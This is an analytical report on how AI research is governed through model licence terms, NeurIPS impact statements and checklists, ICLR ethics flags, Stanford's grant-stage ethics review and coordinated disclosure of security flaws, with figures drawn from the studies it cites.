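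Developers might drop the restrictions because they disagree with them, but they also neglect terms that are much easier to follow. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined models under permissive licences. Even when a model came with the full licence text and a copyright notice, only 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%) led to a program that kept the notice. Few people have moral objections to crediting an author, so carelessness or ignorance probably explains many of the missing notices.

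In the same audit, 74.2% of permissively licensed programs on GitHub contained both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of permissively licensed models on Hugging Face. The design of the two sites may contribute to this difference. GitHub projects conventionally have a separate licence file, whereas Hugging Face developers usually just name the licence in the model card. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations, only seven contained both the licence text and a copyright notice.

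### Enforcement

Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences. A US court treated them as binding under copyright law in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, and in 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching the GPL. Both cases concerned conditions on copying and sharing ordinary software, whereas a ban on harassment restricts what people do with a model. How copyright applies to AI models is also still unsettled. The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues cites the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally more fragile than conditions in a licence itself.

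A developer would also have to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and pay for a lawsuit. A fake photograph doesn't normally reveal which model produced it, and most people who upload models are individuals with no legal department. None of these studies describes a developer suing over a forbidden use. Laufer and colleagues infer from the shift towards permissive licences that the appeal of openness outweighs the threat of legal action. Similarly, hobbyists on Civitai used Stable Diffusion to make models of celebrities despite its licence.

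Use restrictions may still influence companies whose lawyers read licences before approving a product, and they may give a hosting platform a reason to remove a model. A scan of licence files would not detect either effect. Researchers could measure the first by asking companies which models they have rejected because of the licence terms and checking the answers against internal approval records.

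Keeping the restrictions attached to a model would be easier than enforcing them. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that detects licence conflicts and suggests compatible licences. It found at least one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and programs, but they did not test whether developers would accept the suggestions. Hugging Face could also copy the original licence automatically whenever someone uploads an adapted model. At present this would work only for the 29.6% of models whose pages name the model they came from.

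## Impact statements and checklists at NeurIPS

An academic conference can refuse a paper that lacks a required section, whereas Hugging Face lets developers publish a model with an empty card. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, began using this power to make authors consider what harm their work might do. It first required an impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society, and replaced it with a checklist a year later.

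### Why academics follow a conference's rules

Academics need publications to get jobs and grants. In AI, the leading venues are conferences rather than journals (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023, *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*). NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020 (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*) and accepted about 1,900. Someone who has spent a year on a paper is unlikely to risk rejection by leaving out the impact statement.

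This power has limits. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before it decides on them, so a rejection denies them prestige but doesn't suppress the work. Authors also submit after finishing the research. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that ethics boards and funders can intervene earlier, while a researcher can still change the plan. People can also release models without going through a conference, as Yannic Kilcher did with GPT-4chan.

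Some NeurIPS authors work at frontier labs. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) found that 61% of the papers accepted in 2020 had only academic authors, 6% had only company authors, and most of the rest had both. Of the accepted papers, 13% had at least one author from Google.

### The rules from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed using peer review to make researchers discuss the harms of their work as well as its benefits. They hoped this would make likely effects more visible and encourage research on preventing the harmful ones.

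In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a section on its broader impact, both positive and negative. The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers could write that it did not apply to very theoretical work. NeurIPS was unclear about the penalty for a poor statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that one official page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while another warned that NeurIPS might reject papers "for ethical considerations". About 9% of submissions lacked the section, but researchers had to add it if their paper was accepted.

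Reviewers could also flag papers, and flagged papers with good technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that the advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the impact section or removed problematic data.

The organisers of the 2021 conference dropped the separate section, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They introduced a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and social effects. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?", and authors could answer no. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, though NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. The organisers also expanded ethics review and made clear that they could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

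The checklist was still mandatory in 2026, and NeurIPS rejects papers that omit it without sending them to review. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "NA" and add a sentence or two of justification, according to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), which uses the conference's template. The completed checklist appears with the published paper. The handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) does not require a section on broader impacts but says authors should still consider possible harms. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is usually not a reason to reject a paper and asks them to reward authors for being frank.

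The handbook's code of ethics is stricter. Researchers have to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. Ethics reviewers can only advise, but the conference's chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases. For violations discovered later, they can withdraw the paper's published status and inform the author's university.

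The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference, still gave authors extra space for a separate ethics or impact statement in 2025, according to *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025).

### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. The researchers classified 185 statements (10%) as opting out because they said, more or less, that the requirement did not apply. Of those, 45 were borderline, as were 29 others that the researchers counted as genuine attempts, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 11%.

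Opt-out rates varied much more with a paper's subject than with the authors' employer. Authors opted out in 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, but in only 2% of papers on applications. Purely academic teams opted out in 11% of papers and purely industrial teams in 7%, a small difference that depends on just eight industrial statements. It is easier to imagine who might suffer from a medical program than from a new theorem. Three-quarters of theorists still wrote something, although NeurIPS had told them they could skip the statement.

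Authors were somewhat more willing to name benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" per statement and 3.6 for "negative", and 80% of statements contained at least one of the negative words. These counts are crude, as the researchers acknowledge, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a method helping doctors, without using any of the listed words.

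Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements to learn which effects authors discussed. Bias came up in 24% of them, reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on work in 6%. Some authors were specific, including one team that described how its method might affect parole decisions, but others named a whole field, such as psychology, without explaining what would change there. Many warned of technical failures, for instance that a mathematical guarantee would not hold if its assumptions were wrong, but did not always say who would be hurt.

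Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers about impact statements, and 37 of them had submitted a paper. The great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and about five in six had written it without help from outside their team. More than three-quarters believed reviewers had ignored it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the exercise had made them think, and 92% wanted to see examples of good statements. The survey circulated on mailing lists and social media, so people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer.

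### What authors did when statements became optional

After the 2021 change, most authors stopped writing about social effects. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the 2,334 papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of papers had at least attempted one.

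Making the statement optional probably explains most of this fall, but other rules changed too. The discussion now took up space that authors could otherwise use for results, and NeurIPS asked only about negative effects, which authors may have been less keen to describe. The search may also have missed some discussions. The researchers read a dozen of the remaining papers and found no discussions, but the sample was too small to rule out discussions in a fifth of the remaining papers.

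Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements. Although NeurIPS had asked about harms, 84 of the statements (36%) described benefits, and a few described only benefits. In 33 statements the authors attributed possible harm to malicious users, and in 18 they said that theoretical work had no effect on society. Others left the problem to practitioners or future research, often with no guidance beyond a call for "caution".

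Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in 26 statements (11%) and had already carried one out in five (2.2%). If the sample is typical, authors described a safeguard they had already put in place in about 17 of the year's 2,334 papers. Even these safeguards may not have resulted from the need to write a statement. One of the five teams presented a faster algorithm as a remedy for the energy used in training large models. Researchers develop faster algorithms for many reasons, so this team might well have done the same work without writing a statement.

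### Disclosure of crowdworkers' pay

The checklist had a much clearer effect on what authors disclosed about crowdworkers, who are hired online, usually by the task, to label data or judge a model's answers. They are often badly paid. Hawkins and Mittelstadt cite estimates of about $3 an hour for average pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the site that AI researchers used most.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt searched accepted papers for terms such as "annotator" and read the matches to find studies that had used crowdworkers. They recorded whether the authors disclosed what they had paid and whether an ethics board had reviewed the study. NeurIPS had not explicitly asked for either in 2020. In its 2021 checklist, it asked about the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on participants, and about risks to participants, with links to ethics-board approvals "if applicable".

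The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) provides a comparison group. In a code of ethics introduced in 2021, it told authors to report ethics approval but did not mention pay.

| Papers using crowdworkers | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS: disclosed pay | 4 of 34 (12%) | 26 of 48 (54%) |
| NeurIPS: disclosed ethics-board review | 6 of 34 (18%) | 9 of 48 (19%) |
| ICLR: disclosed pay | 3 of 23 (13%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |
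| ICLR: disclosed ethics-board review | 2 of 23 (9%) | 1 of 40 (3%) |

Disclosure of pay rose by 42 percentage points at NeurIPS and hardly changed at ICLR. At the 2020 rate, about six of the 48 NeurIPS papers would have disclosed pay, instead of 26. Disclosure of ethics review rose by only one percentage point.

The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise in pay disclosure, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25 to 60 points. The interval for ethics review runs from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 18, so the checklist may have had a moderate effect that the study could not detect. ICLR is also an imperfect control because authors were not randomly assigned to conferences. Pay disclosure there rose to 5 of 24 papers (21%) in 2022, which suggests that the practice was spreading even without the checklist, though far more slowly than at NeurIPS.

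The question about pay probably worked well because it was specific and easy to answer. Authors who hire crowdworkers know what they paid and can add the figure just before the deadline, when it is too late to ask an ethics board to review the study. The words "if applicable" also let authors decide that the question about ethics review did not apply to them, because American research rules define "human subject" narrowly and researchers disagree about whether the definition covers someone who labels pictures. Over four years, NeurIPS authors disclosed ethics review in 15 papers. Ten of these were among the 22 papers that studied people's behaviour, where the need for review is most obvious.

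The question about societal impacts was vaguer still. Authors had no number to look up, and reviewers had no obvious way to tell an adequate answer from a poor one. We can't tell from the figures how much of the difference came from specific wording and how much from ease of complying. NeurIPS, which already runs randomised experiments on its review process, could find out by randomly assigning authors different versions of a question, such as one about the hourly wage and one about whether they had treated workers fairly.

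Psychologists who use crowdworkers still disclose more. Of their 2021 papers that Hawkins and Mittelstadt examined, 65% reported pay and 72% reported ethics review. Within a year, NeurIPS authors came close to the first figure but remained far below the second, partly because psychologists nearly always study behaviour.

An author can satisfy the checklist by reporting a wage of $3 an hour, so disclosure does not guarantee fair pay. Having to publish the figure might embarrass some researchers into paying more, but Hawkins and Mittelstadt did not compare wages before and after the change.

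### Does writing about harm become a habit?

Prunkl and colleagues argue that writing impact statements repeatedly could lead researchers to choose different projects in the future, because it makes them think about consequences, though supporters don't expect a single paragraph to change a finished project. The statements could also show policymakers which risks AI researchers agree on, and bring researchers into contact with experts in other fields.

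Some of the evidence from 2020 is encouraging, such as the number of theorists who chose to write a statement. OpenAI's GPT-3 team also included people whose main contribution was to analyse misuse, fairness and similar issues. But the theory is about the effects of years of practice, and NeurIPS ended the requirement after one year. The drop to 33% in 2021 shows that one year did not create a lasting habit for most authors, though supporters had not promised that it would.

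Critics expect that writing impact statements repeatedly will produce boilerplate. One respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey predicted that authors would borrow from earlier papers. Prunkl and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that a short section at the end of a paper can make ethics look like a box to tick, and that computer scientists may have no training in predicting social effects. They describe a similar experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Applicants said they felt "out of their depth", while those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

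*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) gives the critics more support. It analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers accepted in 2025 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. EMNLP's checklist draws partly on the one from NeurIPS, and language-processing conferences had used similar forms since 2021. In the main part of the conference, 53% of authors did not report discussing any risks of their work. When authors had to explain a "no" to any question, 44.9% wrote nothing or at most ten words. Some who answered "yes" on risks pointed to a passage that covered only technical limitations.

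Many authors also filled in the checklist carelessly. In 281 of the 1,809 main-conference checklists (15.5%), they contradicted themselves, for example by saying that they had created no dataset or software and then that they had documented it. The paper's abstract gives 6%, which does not match this count.

Jinnath and Zhao have weaker evidence of bad faith than of carelessness. Ten words can be enough to explain why a question does not apply. They also treat a "no" to the question about risks as a claim that the work has none, when it may only mean that the authors didn't discuss any. Without forms from earlier years, they cannot show whether authors became more or less careful with practice.

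### Optional and compulsory statements in AI music research

Barnett and colleagues compared two music-technology conferences with different rules. In 2024 the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) offered authors an optional extra page for ethics. Authors used it in 37 of 133 papers (28%), close to the 33% at NeurIPS in 2021. In eight of these, they did little more than mention ethics-board approval, describe their data or deny that any problem existed. The other 29 papers contained real discussions of ethics.

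The conference on New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) requires a statement, and 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 included one. Many followed the wording of the guidelines, and few went beyond funding and the recruitment of participants. Barnett and colleagues regard this as formulaic, but NIME had asked for funding sources, conflicts of interest and consent, so most authors supplied roughly what it requested. As with crowdworkers' pay, authors answered the specific questions and added little else.

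Authors may also avoid mentioning a harm when admitting it could hurt them or their employer. Copyright came up in 13 of the 29 real discussions at ISMIR. Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on AI music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Only 13 of the 25 contained an ethics statement, and only two of those statements raised copyright infringement as a possible harm. The researchers suspect that companies are wary of admitting the risk, which seems plausible because a written admission could help someone suing them.

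They want audio conferences to require a full page on ethics, publish good examples, and perhaps collect the statements a week before the papers are due. They also urge NeurIPS to reconsider its "long and tedious checklist". The 2020 experience suggests that a compulsory page would get nearly three times as many authors to write something. Authors asked for examples in 2020, and examples might improve the statements, but none of these studies tested whether they do.

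### Checking the answers

A checklist puts more pressure on authors if reviewers can tell when an answer is wrong. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, had five people fill in the NeurIPS checklist for about 80 papers from 2024. They agreed almost perfectly on items such as whether a paper discussed its limitations, but less often on broader impacts. An AI model given the same task matched the human answers on broader impacts only about 65% of the time, often because it answered "no" when a paper had no section with that title. The thesis did not test whether authors answer honestly, but it suggests that reviewers would struggle to enforce the broader impacts question consistently.

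Authors also have a reason to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions to language-processing conferences, which found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. This could be a selection effect, since careful researchers probably write better papers and can honestly answer "yes" to more questions. But some authors gave the same answer to every question.

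*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a 2024 NeurIPS trial of an AI assistant that compared authors' draft checklist answers with their papers and suggested improvements. According to a summary from the Peer Review Congress, a meeting on research publishing, authors changed their answers in 39 of the 40 cases in which they used the assistant more than once, often by writing longer justifications. Some said they also planned to clarify their experiments or data, which would improve the paper itself. But inaccuracy was the most common complaint, and on 14 of the 15 questions, rewriting the checklist answer could raise the score the assistant gave without any change to the paper. NeurIPS concluded that the tool could help authors but should probably not replace human reviewers.

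## Ethics flags at ICLR and ethics review before funding at Stanford

Comparing two versions of the same paper can sometimes show whether an author changed the research, which a completed checklist can't. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) compares versions of papers that had received an ethics flag, a reviewer's formal mark that a submission raises an ethical concern. It covers only papers that were not accepted, because the original reviewers no longer had any power over their authors.

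### Tracing the flagged papers

The researchers, from Harvard and MIT, chose ICLR because it publishes every submission with its reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. An ICLR reviewer flags a paper by ticking a box.

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found that 2,498 submissions, about 5%, had been flagged. The 2021 data contained no flags, and the number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

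Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of coauthors before resubmitting it, so the team searched an index of academic papers for variants of each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms. The search found 6,618 candidates, and software ranked them by similarity to the originals. The researchers read the 601 closest matches beside the originals and confirmed 446 as later versions of the same project. They traced 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers.

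For each pair, they found the concern in the old review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted new text about limitations or harms as a change in wording. They counted a change as substantive only if it involved methods (such as the data, model or experiments) or procedures (such as consent, oversight and release).

| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
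|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Authors had therefore changed a method or procedure in 76 papers, or 17%. Some added safety tests or checks for data leakage, or changed how people labelled the data. Others added a consent process or review by an ethics board, removed identifying details, or changed who could obtain the data.

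### Concessions that disappeared after rejection

ICLR authors can reply to their reviews before the decision, and reviewers can raise their scores in response. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often answered the ethical criticism at length, conceded part of it, and then left the concession out of the next version. They attribute this to reviewers losing leverage after the decision, when a concession can no longer improve the paper's score. The next conference's reviewers may never bring up the same concern.

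That explanation is plausible, though the paper doesn't give the number of cases that fit it, and the researchers chose the 25 papers to cover a range of outcomes. Some authors may have promised more than they had time to do. Others may have dismissed the concern as one person's opinion, since in most of these cases only one of three to five reviewers had raised it. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the submission a 6, while those who hadn't flagged it gave it a 4 or 5. An author who wants to be accepted next time would sensibly address the technical objections first.

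Three authors agreed to interviews. One said the revisions were mostly extra tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, and said review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research. The third accepted several "fair points" but thought the central criticism was about presentation. That author's team had also recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling, so it is not always clear whether a revision only edits the paper or changes the research.

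### How far each limit could move the 17%

With 446 papers, chance alone gives a range of roughly 14% to 21%. Other uncertainties are larger.

The first is the three-quarters of projects that the team did not trace. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the biggest change possible. If the team had found and counted 100 such projects, the share would have risen from 17% to 32% (176 of 546). The search also favoured papers that resembled the originals, so it was more likely to miss redesigned projects. Both problems would make 17% too low. However, many of the missing papers may not be published yet, since 44% of the flags came from the 2026 conference.

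Without a comparison to unflagged papers, the effect of flags could look larger than it is. People whose papers aren't accepted often run new experiments and clean up their data even without a flag. If 10% of similar unflagged papers gained the same kinds of safeguard, flags would explain only about 7 of the 17 percentage points.

Not every flag calls for a change, either. NeurIPS (2022) reported that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in its main track had no apparent ethical issue. If a quarter of the flagged papers at ICLR also had no real problem, and none of their authors changed anything substantive, the 76 papers would make up 23% of the rest. Adding a sentence is also sometimes the right remedy, for example when participants had consented and the authors forgot to say so. In six of the 25 cases that the researchers read closely, the authors were already following the relevant practice.

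Four members of the team did the coding. They met regularly to keep their labels consistent but do not report how often they agreed. Coders who expected authors to resist might have labeled borderline changes as wording changes, which would lower the 17%. Generous coders would have raised it by counting any related improvement. The coders could also have missed changes that authors made but never described.

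The 17% figure comes from the papers themselves, so the small number of interviews doesn't affect it. But the reasons for the 76 changes remain mostly unknown, because only three of the 25 invited researchers responded. Those three may have been unusually interested in peer review or annoyed by it.

The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of flags. Groundless flags probably don't account for all 217 papers with no observable change. Even if a quarter of all 446 flags were groundless and all of those were on these papers, more than 100 papers would still show no observable response to a real concern.

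But the study mostly tested a weak form of ethics review. In 2023 ICLR gave priority for ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, so some of the low-scoring papers in the sample probably received only a reviewer's flag and comment. The study also left out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, and the conference had more power over those. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes how a conference can accept such a paper conditionally while an ethics committee examines it. Authors would probably change more when their paper is about to be accepted.

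### Stanford's condition on grant money

Stanford University began its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to reach researchers before they had made most of their decisions. American university ethics boards protect people who take part in studies, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. Most AI research is therefore outside their scope. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR* how they persuaded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) to withhold grants until applicants had completed the new review.

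Applicants submit a statement, usually about a page long for a small grant, with their proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project will apply those principles. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

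HAI first judges proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to fund to an ethics panel, whose members come from departments such as computer science, philosophy and medicine. Two panel members read each proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must respond before they can receive money. It can recommend against funding as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision.

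One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. It acknowledged that oppressive employers or governments might use them for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and further exchanges, the researchers committed to explaining the design's privacy protections in every paper from the project. Nishi and colleagues would probably have classed that commitment as wording. A team developing AI tutors went further and promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students.

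In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It required a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

### What the applicants said had changed

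Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and heard from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research. The website of Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that figure. Among those who had been required to respond to the panel, 67% reported an influence, but that group included at most ten projects.

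Of 16 researchers interviewed, four named a concrete change they had made. One engineer, whose project concerned buildings and well-being, said the panel's strong reaction had made the team think about leading with privacy, though this was still partly a plan ("we might flip our whole research approach"). Another researcher had changed how the project worked with local experts, and a third had changed the project's approach to privacy and misuse. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the process to influence them. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's comments might have helped, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

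Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and did not know how the researchers had thought about or handled research ethics before the review. A few people had applied to HAI partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Outsiders conducted the interviews, which may have encouraged frank answers, but the grantees had reason to be polite about a scheme attached to their funding. "Influenced the design" could mean anything from a new research question to a minor addition.

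Some of the influence may have come before any panellist commented. One engineer described spending two hours thinking up bad uses for the technology because the team didn't want to look foolish in front of the panel, so reputation motivated them as well as money. Another researcher found the later rounds "a little bit like busy work", because the questions were never going to change the project.

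### Later years and other funders

By November 2024, Stanford's scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. An example in the instructions helped the researchers see that someone could use the software to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel asked them to do more. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help.

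That team clearly did extra work, but the totals only count reviews. HAI does not report how many researchers kept their commitments. It could find out fairly easily, because Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires a final report from every recipient of its grants of up to $75,000. The call still requires a one-page ethics statement and lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria.

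European funders have used similar reviews on a larger scale. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, applicants listed ethical issues in a self-assessment, and every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics review (*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*). At the European Research Council, grant contracts for ethically complex projects include the researchers' commitments, according to *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025). A contract gives the funder firmer grounds to object if a researcher breaks a commitment.

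The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) urged funders and publishers to assess the ethics of computing research, but acknowledged that there was little if any data on the effectiveness of its recommendations. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers*, the organisers of Stanford's ethics review joined calls for more trials with rigorous evaluation.

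### Early review against late review

The main argument for reviewing ethics before funding, as Stanford does, is that researchers who have not yet collected data can still choose different data. At ICLR, authors often made changes that were still possible at the end of a project, such as removing names, running another test or restricting access.

Early reviewers have to judge a plan, though, and researchers often depart from their plans or get unexpected results. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues for reviewing research afterwards as well as beforehand, partly because some researchers treat prior approval as a hurdle to clear and then forget. Conference reviewers can at least read about the dataset or model the researchers actually built.

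Stanford's panel can delay money that researchers need to begin, whereas a conference can only deny recognition to finished work. Stanford loses much of its leverage once HAI has paid, just as a conference does once it has rejected a paper. Rejected authors can submit elsewhere, and Stanford's researchers can look for another funder, an option Bernstein and colleagues mention as a safeguard for academic freedom. Neither kind of review reaches a hobbyist who doesn't need a grant or a publication.

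Stanford's 58% is the share of people who said a process had influenced them, while ICLR's 17% is the share of papers in which outsiders could see a relevant change, so the two figures don't show that early review works three times as well. A stricter measure for Stanford is the four in 16 interviewees (25%) who could name a concrete change. That is much closer to 17%, but it is still self-reported, and with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%. Stanford also questioned people who had just won grants, while Nishi and colleagues followed people whose papers had not been accepted. It would be fairer to compare the papers that came out of Stanford's grants with the original proposals and sort the differences into the categories used for ICLR.

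Early review is probably better at changing a project's design, but the case for this rests more on reasoning about timing than on measured results. Early review is also hard to expand. Stanford's panel reviewed about 160 proposals in roughly five years, while ICLR's reviewers flagged 1,100 papers in 2026 alone. Waeiss and colleagues warn that larger schemes need a lot of academics' time and could become a perfunctory checklist. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require an ethics submission before the full paper, which would face the same difficulty.

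### Should authors disclose earlier flags?

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal would require fewer resources. Authors who resubmit a flagged paper would confidentially tell the new conference the category of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern, while the ordinary reviewers and the people deciding on the paper would learn nothing about the earlier review.

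This would make authors less likely to drop their concessions, because they would know that someone was going to ask again. The question is also specific and easy to answer, like the successful NeurIPS question about crowdworkers' pay.

Confidentiality would be very important because ordinary reviewers who learned of a flag might mark the paper down, which would give authors a strong reason to hide the flag. A conference could check for hidden flags from ICLR, where the reviews are public, but to find flags from other conferences it would need them to share their private records. Authors could still avoid disclosing a flag by posting the paper online or choosing a venue that doesn't ask.

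Groundless flags would also stay with authors when they resubmit. The right to dispute a flag helps only if the new ethics reviewer is willing to dismiss it. After its 2021 conference, NeurIPS found that its ethics reviewers needed to agree more closely on what counts as an ethical issue and when authors have dealt with it properly. Without that agreement, the same paper could satisfy one reviewer and fail with the next. The workload would also be considerable. If flagged papers in 2026 were rejected or withdrawn at the average rate for the whole period, about 800 would have gone back to their authors from ICLR alone that year, though many would never be resubmitted.

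Asking authors to disclose earlier ethics flags seems worth trying for concerns they can still fix, such as identifiable data or an unsafe release. It would do little about a dataset already collected without consent, and some authors would write that they disagreed with the flag. A conference could test disclosure by asking a random half of its authors about earlier flags. Researchers who did not know which half each paper was in could then use the public ICLR reviews to identify the flagged papers in both halves and compare how many had changed a method or procedure.

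## Disclosure of security flaws, from software to AI

Someone who finds a flaw in another person's software can keep some influence over its maker for months by promising to publish the flaw on a fixed date, whereas a conference loses most of its influence over authors once it rejects their paper. Security researchers have turned this into a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Both sides are expected to take a precaution, the finder by waiting to publish and the software's maker, or vendor, by repairing the flaw before the deadline.

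### The 45-day compromise

Around 2000, people who found software flaws disagreed with vendors about whether to tell the public before a fix existed. Vendors opposed it because publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look. Supporters of "full disclosure" published everything at once, sometimes with a working program that exploited the flaw. The company SecurityFocus did this even while still trying to contact the vendor. Its chief technology officer, Elias Levy, defended the practice in Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*, saying that vendors would call a flaw "merely a theoretical problem" until somebody wrote an exploit.

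The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded body that passes reports of flaws to vendors, had a reputation for telling nobody else about them. In October 2000, it announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the vendor had a fix (CERT/CC, 2000). It could change the date in special cases, such as when attackers were already using the flaw. It would not publish exploits.

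Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He was right that some attackers would already know about a flaw, but without the deadline, the person who found it would sometimes have published it before a careful organisation did. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which still sets a 45-day deadline, explains that finders who see no responsible way to publish often go public themselves to force the vendor to act. The deadline assured these finders that the flaw would be published, normally with credit to them.

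Coordinating with vendors later became the usual practice, at least among researchers who responded to one survey. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, from a working group convened by the US government agency NTIA, reports on 414 security researchers. Of these, 92% generally coordinated with vendors in some way, and only 4% typically went straight to a public forum. The group warned that people already familiar with disclosure were more likely to respond.

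### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a longer deadline and enforced it publicly. For over a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came, according to a policy document that the team has since updated (Google Project Zero, 2019).

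Project Zero currently gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor does, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If a fix is almost ready at the deadline, the vendor can get 14 more days. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the deadline is seven days.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 (12.4%) during the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 before users could get a fix. Vendors usually met the deadline, but these figures don't show how often they would have done so without it.

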